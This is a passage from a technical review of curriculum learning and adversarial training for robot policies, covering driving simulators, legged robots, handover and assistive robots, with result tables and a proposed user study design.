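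$$D_t = C(\pi_t), \qquad \pi_{t+1} = \mathrm{Train}(\pi_t, D_t)$$

A task can be a partner, a traffic scene, a stretch of terrain or a combination of these. With a fixed mixture, the task distribution $D$ stays the same throughout training. Engineers can also schedule changes to $D$ in advance, such as harder partners after a million steps, but these changes happen at the same points regardless of how well the learner is doing.

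### Rules for choosing tasks

Many curriculum methods choose tasks by regret, the gap between the best achievable return and the learner's own. In *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, You, Ha and colleagues (2025) explain that if an algorithm keeps proposing the task with the highest regret, and the learner keeps reducing its regret, the learner should end up with the policy whose largest regret on any task is as small as possible. Cooperative regret applies the same measure to partners.

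Since nobody knows the best achievable return, these methods have to estimate it. PAIRED (2020) trains a second learner and compares the two on each task $\theta$:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{regret}}(\theta) = J_\theta(\pi_B) - J_\theta(\pi_A)$$

Here $\pi_A$ is the learner that engineers want to improve and $\pi_B$ is a second learner. If $\pi_A$ succeeds in 5 per cent of attempts and $\pi_B$ in 60 per cent, the estimated regret is 0.55. On an impossible task both fail and the estimate is zero, so the task drops out of the curriculum. But the estimate is also zero for a solvable task that neither learner can do yet.

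Prioritized Level Replay (2021) does without a second learner. It stores tasks that the learner has already tried, scores each one for its learning potential, and returns to the high-scoring ones more often. One common score measures how far the learner's results exceeded its own predictions, because a pleasant surprise suggests there is more to gain. Scores go out of date as the learner improves, so the method mixes two distributions:

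$$P_{\text{replay}} = (1-\rho)\,P_S + \rho\,P_C$$

$P_S$ favours tasks with high scores, and $P_C$ favours tasks that the learner has not tried for a long time. You et al. set $\rho$ to 0.3 when they tested a later version of the method, so 30 per cent of replayed tasks came from $P_C$.

A simpler rule multiplies the learner's success rate on a task by its failure rate:

| Success rate | Failure rate | Success × failure |
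|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.0475 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.0475 |

The product of a task's success and failure rates is largest when the robot completes the task half the time. It equals half the chance that two attempts at the task end differently, and PPO needs such differences to identify which actions work better. This reasoning fits tasks with an all-or-nothing reward. The scratching robot also earns reward for bringing its tool closer to the itch, so it can learn from a task it never completes, but choosing tasks by this product would give that task no practice.

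### Is the retraining a curriculum?

He and colleagues chose the adversarial partners for Robust GT, their retrained policy, because those partners exposed weaknesses in the existing policy, so to that extent the tasks depended on the learner. The training also went from easy to hard, since the robot learned to assist an ordinary partner before it trained with adversarial ones.

But the set of partners and their 15 per cent share stayed fixed during retraining. He and colleagues applied the rule $C$ once, partly by hand, and then trained on the result, so their procedure is a single step of a curriculum. It would be a full curriculum if they repeated the whole loop, with new adversaries and a new selection each time.

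Suppose three adversarial partners each appear in 5 per cent of episodes, and the robot masters two of them halfway through training. Two thirds of its remaining adversarial practice then goes to partners it can already handle. A curriculum could instead give all 15 per cent of episodes to the third partner, tripling the robot's practice with it.

The selection rule was also different from those above, because it looked for low reward without checking whether the robot could do better.

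To support the comparison, they cite *Understanding the Complexity Gains of Single-Task RL with a Curriculum* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2023), which studies how a curriculum makes learning a single task more efficient, and *Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2022), which studies how reward design affects the amount of experience an agent needs. Neither paper is about robustness to unfamiliar partners. More efficient training could be a reason to continue from the existing scratching policy instead of training a new one on the mixture, but it would not make the finished policy any harder to attack. The parallel with reward design is even weaker, because the retraining changed the partners and not the reward.

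Engineers could test whether the order mattered by training a new policy on the final mixture from the start, for the same total number of steps, and comparing it with Robust GT.

### Separating the scenes from the sampling

The most detailed evidence on adaptive training comes from simulated driving. *CAT* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2023) altered another vehicle's path in recorded traffic scenes so that it endangered the car being trained. It kept generating new scenes as the car's driving improved, and the trained car drove more safely on held-out scenes, in both recorded and dangerous traffic.

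To choose a path, CAT multiplies three probabilities: that a driver would take the path, that the car would respond in a particular way, and that the two would then collide. The first factor serves a similar purpose to RIGID's naturalness score. None of the three accounts for whether the car could have avoided the collision.

Mei and colleagues built on CAT with a method called AlignADV. They separately tested making the generated scenes solvable and adapting how often the driving policy trains on each one. They used 382 recorded scenes for training and 98 for testing, each nine seconds long.

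#### Making the scenes solvable

For each scene, the generator proposes 32 paths for the threatening vehicle. A rule-based driver that knows where every other vehicle will go drives through the scene once for each path. A path counts as solvable if this driver avoids a collision and completes at least 85 per cent of its route.

Mei and colleagues used these results to fine-tune the generator, making it more likely to produce solvable paths and less likely to produce unsolvable ones. The number of unsolvable paths fell from 606 to 20, or from about 4 per cent of the total to 0.1 per cent. The remaining scenes were about as dangerous, with an average minimum time to collision of 0.58 seconds before and after fine-tuning.

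More than 4 per cent of the scenes in CAT's training may have been unsolvable, because CAT picks the path most likely to cause a collision. The check is also imperfect. It relies on knowledge of the future that a real car lacks, and its simple rule-based driver will fail in some scenes that a better driver could handle.

#### Predicting where the car will fail

To adapt the sampling, AlignADV needs an estimate of how well the current policy would do in each stored scene. Simulating every scene after each update would take too long, so a neural network predicts the chance of success. The network receives the policy's actions in 149 standard situations, which Mei and colleagues call a *behavioural fingerprint*. It also receives the current policy's actions in states that an earlier policy reached in the same scene, and several estimates of future reward.

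The network predicted success or failure correctly 72.9 per cent of the time. It was more accurate in the tenth of cases with the lowest predicted success, where the policy failed 88.5 per cent of the time. Removing the fingerprint, which Mei and colleagues call essential, reduced these figures only to 72.8 and 87.4 per cent.

If $\hat p$ is the predicted chance of success in a scene, its sampling weight is

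$$W = 1 - \hat p$$

AlignADV has the car practise a scene with a 20 per cent predicted success rate four times as often as one with an 80 per cent rate. It recalculates these weights every 25,000 steps over a million training steps.

#### A rising share of adversarial scenes

AlignADV also generates adversarial scenes more often as training proceeds. At step $t$ of $T$, the chance of altering the selected scene is

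$$g(t) = \min\left(0.9,\; 1.8\,\frac{t}{T}\right)$$

This gives 0 at the start, 45 per cent a quarter of the way through, and 90 per cent from halfway onwards. Unlike the sampling weights, the schedule depends only on time.

The true adversarial share is higher than these figures because the library keeps up to five altered versions of each recorded scene. Once the library is full, five in six stored scenes are adversarial. If all stored scenes had equal weight, only about one episode in 60 would use an unaltered recording. Robust GT had ordinary partners in 85 per cent of its episodes.

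#### What each change added

The table gives crash rates in per cent, with the spread between training runs. The last four rows all use the solvable generator.

| Training method | Normal traffic | Adversarial traffic |
|---|---:|---:|
| Recorded scenes only | 18.65 ± 2.70 | 40.31 ± 1.49 |
| Unfiltered adversarial scenes (CAT) | 15.95 ± 1.30 | 35.77 ± 1.95 |
| Solvable scenes, random sampling | 14.79 ± 2.57 | 33.27 ± 1.34 |
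| Solvable scenes, fixed difficulty scores | 14.70 ± 2.32 | 35.50 ± 4.37 |
| Solvable scenes, past performance | 14.85 ± 1.07 | 34.97 ± 1.85 |
| Solvable scenes, predicted success (AlignADV) | 11.80 ± 1.78 | 31.37 ± 3.51 |

The average crash rate falls from recorded scenes to CAT, then to solvable scenes with random sampling, then to AlignADV, but many of the spreads overlap. CAT clearly improves on recorded scenes in adversarial traffic, but its improvement in normal traffic is uncertain. The benefit of using solvable scenes is uncertain because the spreads for CAT and for solvable scenes with random sampling overlap in both settings. The benefit of sampling by predicted success instead of at random is also uncertain. Together, the two changes clearly improve on CAT only in normal traffic, where the spread is 10.02 to 13.58 for AlignADV and 14.65 to 17.25 for CAT.

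Sampling by fixed difficulty scores or past performance did no better than random sampling in normal traffic, and slightly worse on average in adversarial traffic. So a non-random order is not enough to improve training. If AlignADV's gain is real, it comes from an up-to-date estimate of what the car can do.

The car also learned faster. Its crash rate in normal traffic fell below 16 per cent after 564,274 steps, 40.6 per cent fewer than the 950,002 CAT needed. Sampling solvable scenes at random reduced the steps by 27.1 per cent, which is most of the reduction. These figures exclude training the predictor, which needs records from many saved policies and two expert policies.

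The car did best in normal traffic even though it rarely trained on unaltered recordings. The altered scenes keep the same roads and most of the original traffic, so they probably still give the car plenty of ordinary driving practice. This may explain why it didn't show the forgetting found in other experiments. An adversarial partner who moves the itchy arm differently throughout an episode changes much more of the ordinary task.

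### Why failure weighting needs solvable tasks

AlignADV gives the most weight to scenes where the car is most likely to fail. Without the fine-tuned generator, this rule would work poorly, because an impossible scene has a success rate of zero and so always gets the maximum weight of 1.

The problem grows as the policy improves. Suppose 4 per cent of scenes are unsolvable and the car succeeds 95 per cent of the time in the rest. The unsolvable scenes then take up

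$$\frac{0.04 \times 1}{0.04 \times 1 + 0.96 \times 0.05} \approx 45\%$$

of its training. If the car improves to 99 per cent, they take up 81 per cent. With only 0.13 per cent of scenes unsolvable, as after fine-tuning, the figures are 2.5 and 12 per cent.

Multiplying the success rate by the failure rate avoids this, since the product is zero for an impossible task. But it is also zero for a solvable task that the current policy always fails. Failure weighting gives that task as much practice as possible, which is better if PPO can find an improvement but wastes time otherwise.

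Failure weighting is closely related to regret, the gap between the best achievable success rate and the current policy's success rate $p$. If some policy could succeed every time, the regret is $1 - p$, which is the failure rate. The solvability check therefore turns the failure rate from a measure of difficulty into an approximate measure of how much the policy could improve.

### Raising the intensity gradually

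A curriculum can also adjust how severe each adversarial case is. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, an earlier paper by many of the same researchers, introduced a driving method called SAGE that does this. The team fine-tuned one generator to give priority to danger and another to give priority to realistic driving, then blended their network weights:

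$$\theta(\lambda) = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{real}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{adv}}$$

Raising $\lambda$ makes the other vehicle more aggressive without further training of the generator. During the car's training, $\lambda$ rises steadily, and the weight given to danger when choosing among possible paths rises from 0.5 to 1. The chance of meeting an adversarial vehicle rises from 10 to 90 per cent by the halfway point. The attacks target the car's recent behaviour, but the schedule does not depend on the car's progress. The researchers leave adaptive schedules to future work.

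The SAGE-trained car did well both in recorded traffic and in SAGE's own most dangerous scenes. It collided in 31 per cent of those scenes, compared with 37 per cent for a CAT-trained car and 44 per cent for one trained only on recorded traffic. It also completed 69 per cent of its route on average, while the CAT-trained car completed 58 per cent, slightly less than the car trained only on recorded traffic.

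The researchers then tested the cars in scenes from other generators. In CAT's scenes, the SAGE-trained and CAT-trained cars had similar collision rates of 30.7 and 29.8 per cent. Each of the three adversarial training methods produced the lowest collision rate in its own kind of scene, so part of SAGE's advantage came from testing its cars in the kind of scene they had trained in. The comparison with CAT also changes both the generator and the intensity of the scenes, so it is impossible to tell how much the gradual increase in intensity contributed.

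RIGID could provide a similar control for human movement. Engineers could lower its penalty on unnatural behaviour step by step to introduce the milder partners first. Some steps would still be large, because the partners' movements change abruptly as the penalty changes.

### Building new tasks from failures

AlignADV and SAGE alter traffic scenes that already exist. Sometimes a robot needs a new kind of task. Parameswaran, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *FCTS*, studied a four-legged robot learning to cross rubble, gaps and beams. Their method uses the robot's failures to design its next training terrain:

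1. **Test the policy** in 512 simulated trials on each of a fixed set of terrains.
2. **Find the typical failure.** The method picks the place where the robot most often stops, and records its posture, the cause of failure and the shape of the surrounding ground.
3. **Write new terrain.** A language model uses this record to write code for three terrains. One reproduces the failure, another varies the ground while keeping the same difficulty, and the last combines both.
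4. **Continue training.** Half the training terrain is new and half comes from earlier rounds, which limits forgetting.

Since a new terrain may help or harm the robot's training, FCTS keeps several versions of the policy in a tree. Each branch is a different sequence of training terrains. The search usually extends the branches that have produced the best policies, but it also tries some less explored ones. To judge whether a new policy is a good starting point for more training, the search runs three further sequences of two training rounds each and measures the results. A search takes 24 hours and produces about 25 new policies.

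The researchers tested the robot on simulated copies of real construction and disaster sites that they had kept out of training. The table shows the percentage of trials in which the robot finished the course. The comparison methods were a hand-designed curriculum and two versions of Eurekaverse, which uses a language model to write terrain but receives only overall performance scores.

| Course | Best comparison method | FCTS |
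|---|---:|---:|
| Debris, easy | 31.5% | 84.0% |
| Debris, medium | 28.4% | 85.8% |
| Debris, hard | 14.9% | 44.7% |
| Debris, very hard | 0.8% | 11.4% |
| Exposed beams, medium | 25.0% | 10.2% |
| Exposed beams, hard | 23.8% | 27.7% |

FCTS led by 27.7 to 23.8 per cent on the hard beam course, but Eurekaverse was clearly better on the medium one. The large gains on debris need qualification because FCTS keeps all the policies from its search, and the researchers chose the one that performed best on a copy of the target site. The test site therefore influenced the choice of policy, even though the robot had never trained there. An engineer who has scanned a site in advance could do the same, but the results are weaker evidence of performance at sites that nobody has scanned.

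One version of Eurekaverse received the same information about the fixed test terrains as FCTS, so this information alone does not explain the gains. Parameswaran and colleagues did not test the detailed failure records and the tree search separately, so either or both could be responsible. They also ran a policy on a real robot, which crossed a pallet, a raised block and a flight of stairs, but they report no success rate.

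The same approach could work for partners. An engineer could record how the partner moves when the scratching robot usually fails, then generate partners who repeat that movement with different timing or from a different posture. But copying the scene would not be enough to reproduce a failure, because a person, unlike rubble, reacts to the robot.

### Curricula over partners

ROTATE is a curriculum over partners, since it trains each new partner against the current robot. You et al. instead choose existing partners and kitchen layouts jointly. They generated 6,000 Overcooked layouts and used frozen earlier versions of the agent as partners. Their method favours the partner with the lowest return in any stored layout, then that partner's low-return layouts.

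With a simulated human partner, this agent scored higher than agents trained with three other methods in all five unfamiliar kitchens. Two of the methods chose tasks by estimated regret, and the third chose layouts at random. In a study with 20 people, this agent did best in every kitchen except the hardest.

These results seem to contradict those of Wang et al., who found that minimizing return usually worked badly. The available partners probably explain the difference. Wang et al.'s return-minimizing method trained partners to cause low returns, which rewarded sabotage. You et al. chose among partners that had all learned to cooperate, and a path-finding program checked that players could reach the equipment in every layout, so most of their low-return cases were probably solvable.

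Their estimate of regret was also indirect, because it came from errors in the agent's own predictions, not from a best response trained for each partner. As training went on, the regret-based method, MAESTRO, filled its store with easier kitchens, while the return-based method filled its store with harder ones. The experiment is good evidence against this way of estimating regret, but not against regret itself. You et al. acknowledge that choosing by low return can lead to tasks that are too hard to learn from, and that earlier versions of one agent do not provide much variety.

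### When adapting the mixture helps

A fair test of adaptive sampling would give two robots the same tasks and the same amount of training, and vary only how often each task comes up. Most of these experiments vary more than that. FCTS trains on different terrain from the methods it is compared with, and You and colleagues' random method also lacks the population of earlier partners that their own method uses.

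*A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* is the closest test with partners. Shifting the weights among a fixed set of partners roughly doubled the return in the worst pairing. Mei and colleagues' sampling comparison is almost as direct a test, but its gain over random sampling is within the spread between runs. Adaptive weights can therefore beat a fixed mixture, though the evidence comes from a cooking game and, more weakly, from driving. Nobody has shown this advantage for a robot that physically assists a person.

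Sampling by past performance may work better for an assistive robot than it did in the driving experiments, where it probably failed because there were too few recorded attempts at each scene. A million steps amount to roughly 12,000 full-length episodes, and a full library holds 2,292 scenes, so the car would see each scene only about five times during training. A scratching robot might train with only six adversarial partners. If they made up 15 per cent of episodes, with 96 episodes per batch, ten batches would give about 24 recent attempts with each partner. Engineers could use these results to adjust the mixture without training a separate predictor. If a partner still caused constant failure, they could train a best response to it to check whether it was worth keeping.

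## Results with people and physical robots

Most of the evidence so far comes from simulators. People used the scratching robots from He and colleagues' study in virtual reality, but only with the original policies, not the retrained one. A policy that withstands simulated adversaries could still fail in use if the simulator's physics is wrong, if its simulated people move unlike real ones, or if real people change their behaviour in response to the robot.

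### What simulation leaves out

Errors in the simulated physics can make a policy fail even when people behave as expected. In *i-Sim2Real*, Abeyruwan, Graesser and colleagues (2022) trained a robot arm in simulation to play table tennis with people. The policy failed completely on the real arm until they simulated the delay in its sensors. They tried several training algorithms, including PPO, and only one, a form of evolutionary search, transferred well. The robot in *Learning Robot Policies for Whole-Body Mobility Assistance via Dynamic Human Motion Generation* helps people stand up. After simulated training, its real arms moved in the right direction but did not reliably reach the necessary height. The researchers trained it further on five real demonstrations, about six and a half minutes of data, before testing it with one able-bodied person.

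Synthetic human motion seems to be a smaller problem, at least when people hand objects to a robot. *SynH2R* (Christen, Feng and colleagues, 2023) trained a robot on computer-generated handovers, and the robot did about as well as those trained on recorded human motion, both in simulation and on real hardware. In a user study in the thesis *Modeling Dynamic Hand-Object Interactions with Applications to Human-Robot Handovers* (2025), people found it hard to tell the two kinds of robot apart. These are ordinary handovers, however, and a simulator can reproduce typical movements well without covering unusual ones. *GenPHRI* (2026) tested a simulation-trained scratching robot with real participants. The robot succeeded at an average of 79 per cent of its targets when participants kept the arm still and 63 per cent when they moved it, which its training had not covered. Results varied widely around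 both averages.

*Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) builds simulated partners with human-like limits on perception and movement. They behave roughly like real players but vary less, and the planned test with people has not yet been run.

A person who adapts to a robot can make it look better than it is. In *Co^2Gen* (2026), robot arms tended to succeed more often when a person controlled the other arm than when another policy did. The researchers suspect this is because people are better at noticing and responding to their partner's signals. Someone who is weak or in pain may not be able to compensate, so a care robot could do well with healthy volunteers and worse with its intended users.

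### People as adversaries

Engineers can avoid simulated people by asking real ones to attack the robot. Duan, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Robot Learning via Human Adversarial Games*, did this with a simulated robot that chooses from a camera image where and at what angle to grasp an object. After each successful grasp, a participant used a keyboard to pull the object in one of six directions with a fixed force. The robot's reward was

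$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the grasp fails} \\ 1 & \text{if the grasp survives the pull} \\ 1-\alpha & \text{if the person pulls the object free} \end{cases}$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much a lost object counts against the robot. The network had already learned to grasp other objects, so this was continued training, with an adversary present in every episode.

The study had 25 participants, five for each of five objects, and each trained the robot for about ten minutes. Duan and colleagues told them to make the robot fail but didn't tell them it was learning. For comparison, one robot trained against a simulated adversary and another practised alone, learning only from whether its grasps succeeded. The test consisted of 50 grasps, each followed by a pull in a random direction. The table shows the percentage of times the robot kept hold of the object. The figures for human adversaries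 are averages over five participants.

| Object | Human adversary | Simulated adversary | No adversary |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bottle | 40.0 | 38 | 4 |
| T-shape | 46.8 | 54 | 34 |
| Half-nut | 36.0 | 38 | 36 |
| Round nut | 46.0 | 50 | 40 |
| Stick | 67.2 | 54 | 18 |
| Average | 47.2 | 46.8 | 26.4 |

Training with a human adversary was significantly better than training without an adversary, but not significantly different from training with a simulated one. Duan and colleagues had expected people to do better because they understand how objects behave. That understanding seemed to help with the stick, which often came free only when pulled along its length. It made little difference with the bottle, because almost any pull could free a badly held one. At least one participant began to help the robot by avoiding difficult pulls.

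In a harder version, the robot faced all five objects in random positions. One of the researchers, an expert, acted as the adversary for 200 episodes. The robot then kept hold of 34 per cent of objects under random pulls, compared with 22 per cent after training with a simulated adversary, but the comparison included only one human adversary.

People supplied the attacks in these experiments but took no part in the final tests, and the robot was simulated throughout. The results suggest that an algorithm can replace human attackers in a simple task, but they do not show whether a robot trained with either kind of attacker would cope with new people.

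### Retraining a physical walking robot

The best evidence on hardware comes from a robot that works alone, the four-legged walker ANYmal. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) attacked its controllers in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*. Their adversary could change the robot's speed commands, add errors of up to 3 degrees to its estimate of its own tilt, and push its feet with up to 15 newtons, but it could change each of these only gradually. These limits serve the same purpose as RIGID's naturalness score and have some basis in measurement, since the tilt estimate was off by almost 3 degrees at times during ordinary walking on a flat floor.

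Reversing the robot's reward did not produce an adversary that could make the robot fall. Much of that reward depends on details such as keeping to the commanded speed, so the adversary learned to make the robot walk badly. Shi and colleagues instead penalized the adversary for every step the robot stayed up, and gave it small bonuses for tilting or shaking the body and overloading the joints. RIGID reverses the task reward, so it could have the same problem in tasks where injury makes up only a small part of the score.

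The main target was a controller that had been used in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, an underground robotics competition, and rarely failed in the field. An adversary that altered only the commands and the tilt estimate made the robot lose its balance on flat ground, both in simulation and in reality. When the researchers capped the tilt error at 2 degrees, the attack failed in both cases. The weakness found in simulation was therefore real, and the simulator predicted fairly well how large an error would trigger it.

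Shi and colleagues then continued training the controller from its saved state. The robot faced the learned adversary, instead of the usual random disturbances, with a probability of 5 per cent. They kept this probability low because frequent attacks can make a robot too cautious. New adversaries trained against the retrained controller could not make it fall, even with tilt errors of up to 5 degrees. The real robot also withstood these attacks while an operator pushed it. It coped better than before on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, and walked over sand, ditches and steep paths outdoors. Its average error in following speed commands changed by no more than 0.008 metres per second on any of four kinds of terrain.

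This is strong evidence that a small share of adversarial training can help a physical robot without harming its ordinary performance. However, the physical trials are demonstrations without success rates, and the main experiment has no control that received the same extra training without the adversary. The failed attacks also don't rule out other weaknesses. When the team retrained a simpler controller against pushes from one side, a new adversary made the robot fall by pushing from the other, and fixing that took another round of training.

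People were poor at finding these weaknesses. Shi and colleagues gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to make the simpler controller fall in simulation, using joysticks to push the robot and change its commands. Only three succeeded. The robot stayed up for an average of 4.0 to 11.5 seconds against these three and 1.4 seconds against a trained adversary. A short user study in which nobody makes the robot fall is therefore weak evidence that the robot is safe.

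### When a person disrupts the task

*HRIBench* tests three current robot policies in simulation with people in different roles. The best success rate was 53 per cent when the person gave instructions and 50 per cent when the person worked alongside the robot. When the person disrupted the task, all three policies succeeded only 10 per cent of the time. They usually followed the right order of steps, but often carried on with the original plan after the person had changed the situation. The disruptions followed a fixed schedule that took no account of any policy's weaknesses, so an adversarial search could probably find disruptions that cause more failures.

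Simulated practice with people improved results on a real arm. A policy trained only on 20 real demonstrations per task succeeded in 3 of 30 trials. Another policy, trained on simulated interactions and then on the same demonstrations, succeeded in 13 of 30. In the task with a disruptive person, success rose from 0 to 4 out of 10 trials. The second policy had more training data overall, which may explain part of the gain.

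*HARP-Bench* kept the amount of training equal, and its results are less encouraging. A real arm trained only in simulation, without people, emptied a bin in 40 per cent of attempts when it worked alone, in 13 per cent when a person did part of the job, and never when a person interrupted. Training with a simulated person who did part of the job raised the success rate in that condition from 13 to 33 per cent, but training with one who interrupted left the success rate under interruption at zero. Each figure comes from 30 trials. The simulated people followed scripts, whereas the real person followed the same general plan with their own movements and timing.

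### Preparing for unfamiliar timing without an adversary

Timing alone can cause a failure this severe. In *When Will You Hand It Over?*, Khoshnazar, Degany and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated humanoid robot to take a parcel from a partner that was learning at the same time. The two shared a reward, so the partner always offered the parcel immediately, and the robot learned to reach for it at one particular moment. When the researchers delayed the same partner by one second, the robot's success rate fell from 95 to 6 per cent.

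To fix this, Khoshnazar and colleagues continued training with a random delay before each offer. The partner kept its hand still for a time drawn uniformly between zero and one second. The robot couldn't observe the delay, so it had to watch the partner to tell when the offer began. They gave a control the same amount of extra training without the delays. The table shows success rates in per cent, with one figure for each of two training runs. A handover counted as successful only if the parcel stayed supported and the robot did not press hard on the partner's hand.

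| Partner | Before | Extra training only | Extra training with delays |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Familiar, no delay | 95.0 / 87.0 | 97.5 / 91.5 | 95.5 / 93.0 |
| Familiar, one-second delay | 6.0 / 33.5 | 28.0 / 33.5 | 93.5 / 89.0 |
| Unfamiliar | 30.5 / 30.5 | 35.0 / 41.0 | 80.5 / 80.0 |

The control shows that the delays caused most of the improvement. The robot's handover success rate also rose with partners whose delays were longer than any in training, from 23.5 to 77.0 per cent and from 11.0 to 55.5 per cent. With a wider set of unfamiliar partners, forceful contact fell from 10.7 to 1.9 per cent of episodes and from 7.9 to 2.5 per cent.

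This method uses far fewer resources than an adversarial search, but engineers have to know what to vary. Khoshnazar and colleagues found the cause by changing one feature of the partner at a time. Even after retraining, the robot succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time with partners who withdrew for good if it moved the parcel too early. An adversary might have found that weakness without anyone thinking of it first. RIGID might not have found the timing problem, because its discriminator has no memory. Khoshnazar and colleagues simulated all the partners in the handover study and leave tests with people to future work.

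### Partners who stop or change height

Real people took part in tests of HALO, a training method described in *Learning Human-Robot Collaboration via Heterogeneous-Agent Lyapunov Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2026). In training, the robot and a simulated partner learn together. Each normally updates its policy as though the other's were fixed, so both can keep adapting to behavior that the other has already changed. HALO measures how far these separate updates differ from the one that would most improve their joint return, and corrects them to reduce the difference.

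A real humanoid robot then carried objects with a person, who sometimes stopped without warning or changed height. The researchers compared HALO with PCGrad, another way of correcting the updates during joint training, and with training alongside a scripted partner, a moving load whose height, speed and direction changed slightly at random. When the person halted while carrying a long board, the robot trained with the scripted partner dropped it in all five trials, while the robots trained with HALO and PCGrad each dropped it once. In a narrow passage, the robot trained with the scripted partner dropped the object in three of five trials, and the robots trained with HALO and PCGrad never dropped it.

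Training with a partner that learns therefore seems to matter more than the particular correction, though this is uncertain because the script-trained robot also received less detailed information about its partner. Neither method searched for failures, so while the results show the value of responsive training partners, they don't show whether adversarial ones help.

### The missing test

Nobody appears to have published a study in which a robot was retrained on partner failures found by an adversarial search and then tested with people. The closest is the table-tennis experiment by Abeyruwan and colleagues. They recorded how each of five players hit the ball, trained a robot in simulation on similar shots, and then had the real robot practise with that player. They updated the simulated player from the new recordings and repeated the process. For four of the five players, rallies were 70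 to 175 per cent longer than with a robot that had the same amount of real practice but no updates to its simulated player. The players tested the policies in random order without knowing which was which. However, the updates were based on the players' ordinary shots, not on failures found by an adversarial search, and most tests involved the person who had trained the robot.

A study of the scratching robot could fill the gap by comparing four policies that start from the same saved version:

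1. the original policy, with no further training
2. one with extra training alongside ordinary partners only
3. one with the same amount of extra training, including partners whose movements and timing vary at random
4. one with the same amount of extra training, including solvable failures from an adversarial search.

The random and adversarial partners should appear in the same share of episodes. Engineers should also repeat each kind of training with several random seeds.

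Participants should be people whose movements were not used in training. Each would use all four kinds of policy in random order, and neither they nor the person running the session would know which was which. Tests in virtual reality would expose the policies to real human movement without risk of injury. Tests on a physical arm with strict force limits could follow, first with healthy volunteers and then with people who need this kind of help. Repeated sessions would show whether people learn to work around the robot's weaknesses.

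Each participant would first behave normally and then follow prompts for plausible disruptions, such as coughing, reaching for a glass or pulling the arm back. The prompts would make the study much smaller. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the rate of harmful contact from $p_1$ to $p_2$, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each policy needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

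episodes. If retraining halves the rate from 2 to 1 per cent, that is about 2,300 episodes per policy, or 58 from each of 40 participants. If the prompts raise these rates to 20 and 10 per cent, about 200 are enough, or five from each participant. The real numbers would be somewhat higher because episodes with the same person tend to resemble each other.

Measures of harm should include contact with the wrong part of the body, peak force and emergency stops. Measures of ordinary performance should include success, time to reach the itch, average return and the participant's comfort. Engineers need both because a robot that stays away from people can avoid hitting them while failing at its task. Similarly, *MobileH2R* (2025) notes that in handovers, robots that run out of time before approaching have fewer chances to touch the person or drop the object. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*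 (2024) recommends reporting each type of failure and how often it occurs, which would show whether retraining had replaced one dangerous movement with another.

The most useful comparison would be between policies trained with random partners and those trained with adversarial partners. If both caused equally little harm, engineers could skip the adversarial search. If the adversarially trained policy did better only after prompts, its value would depend on how often such disruptions happen during care. Engineers could estimate this from recordings of people with their carers.
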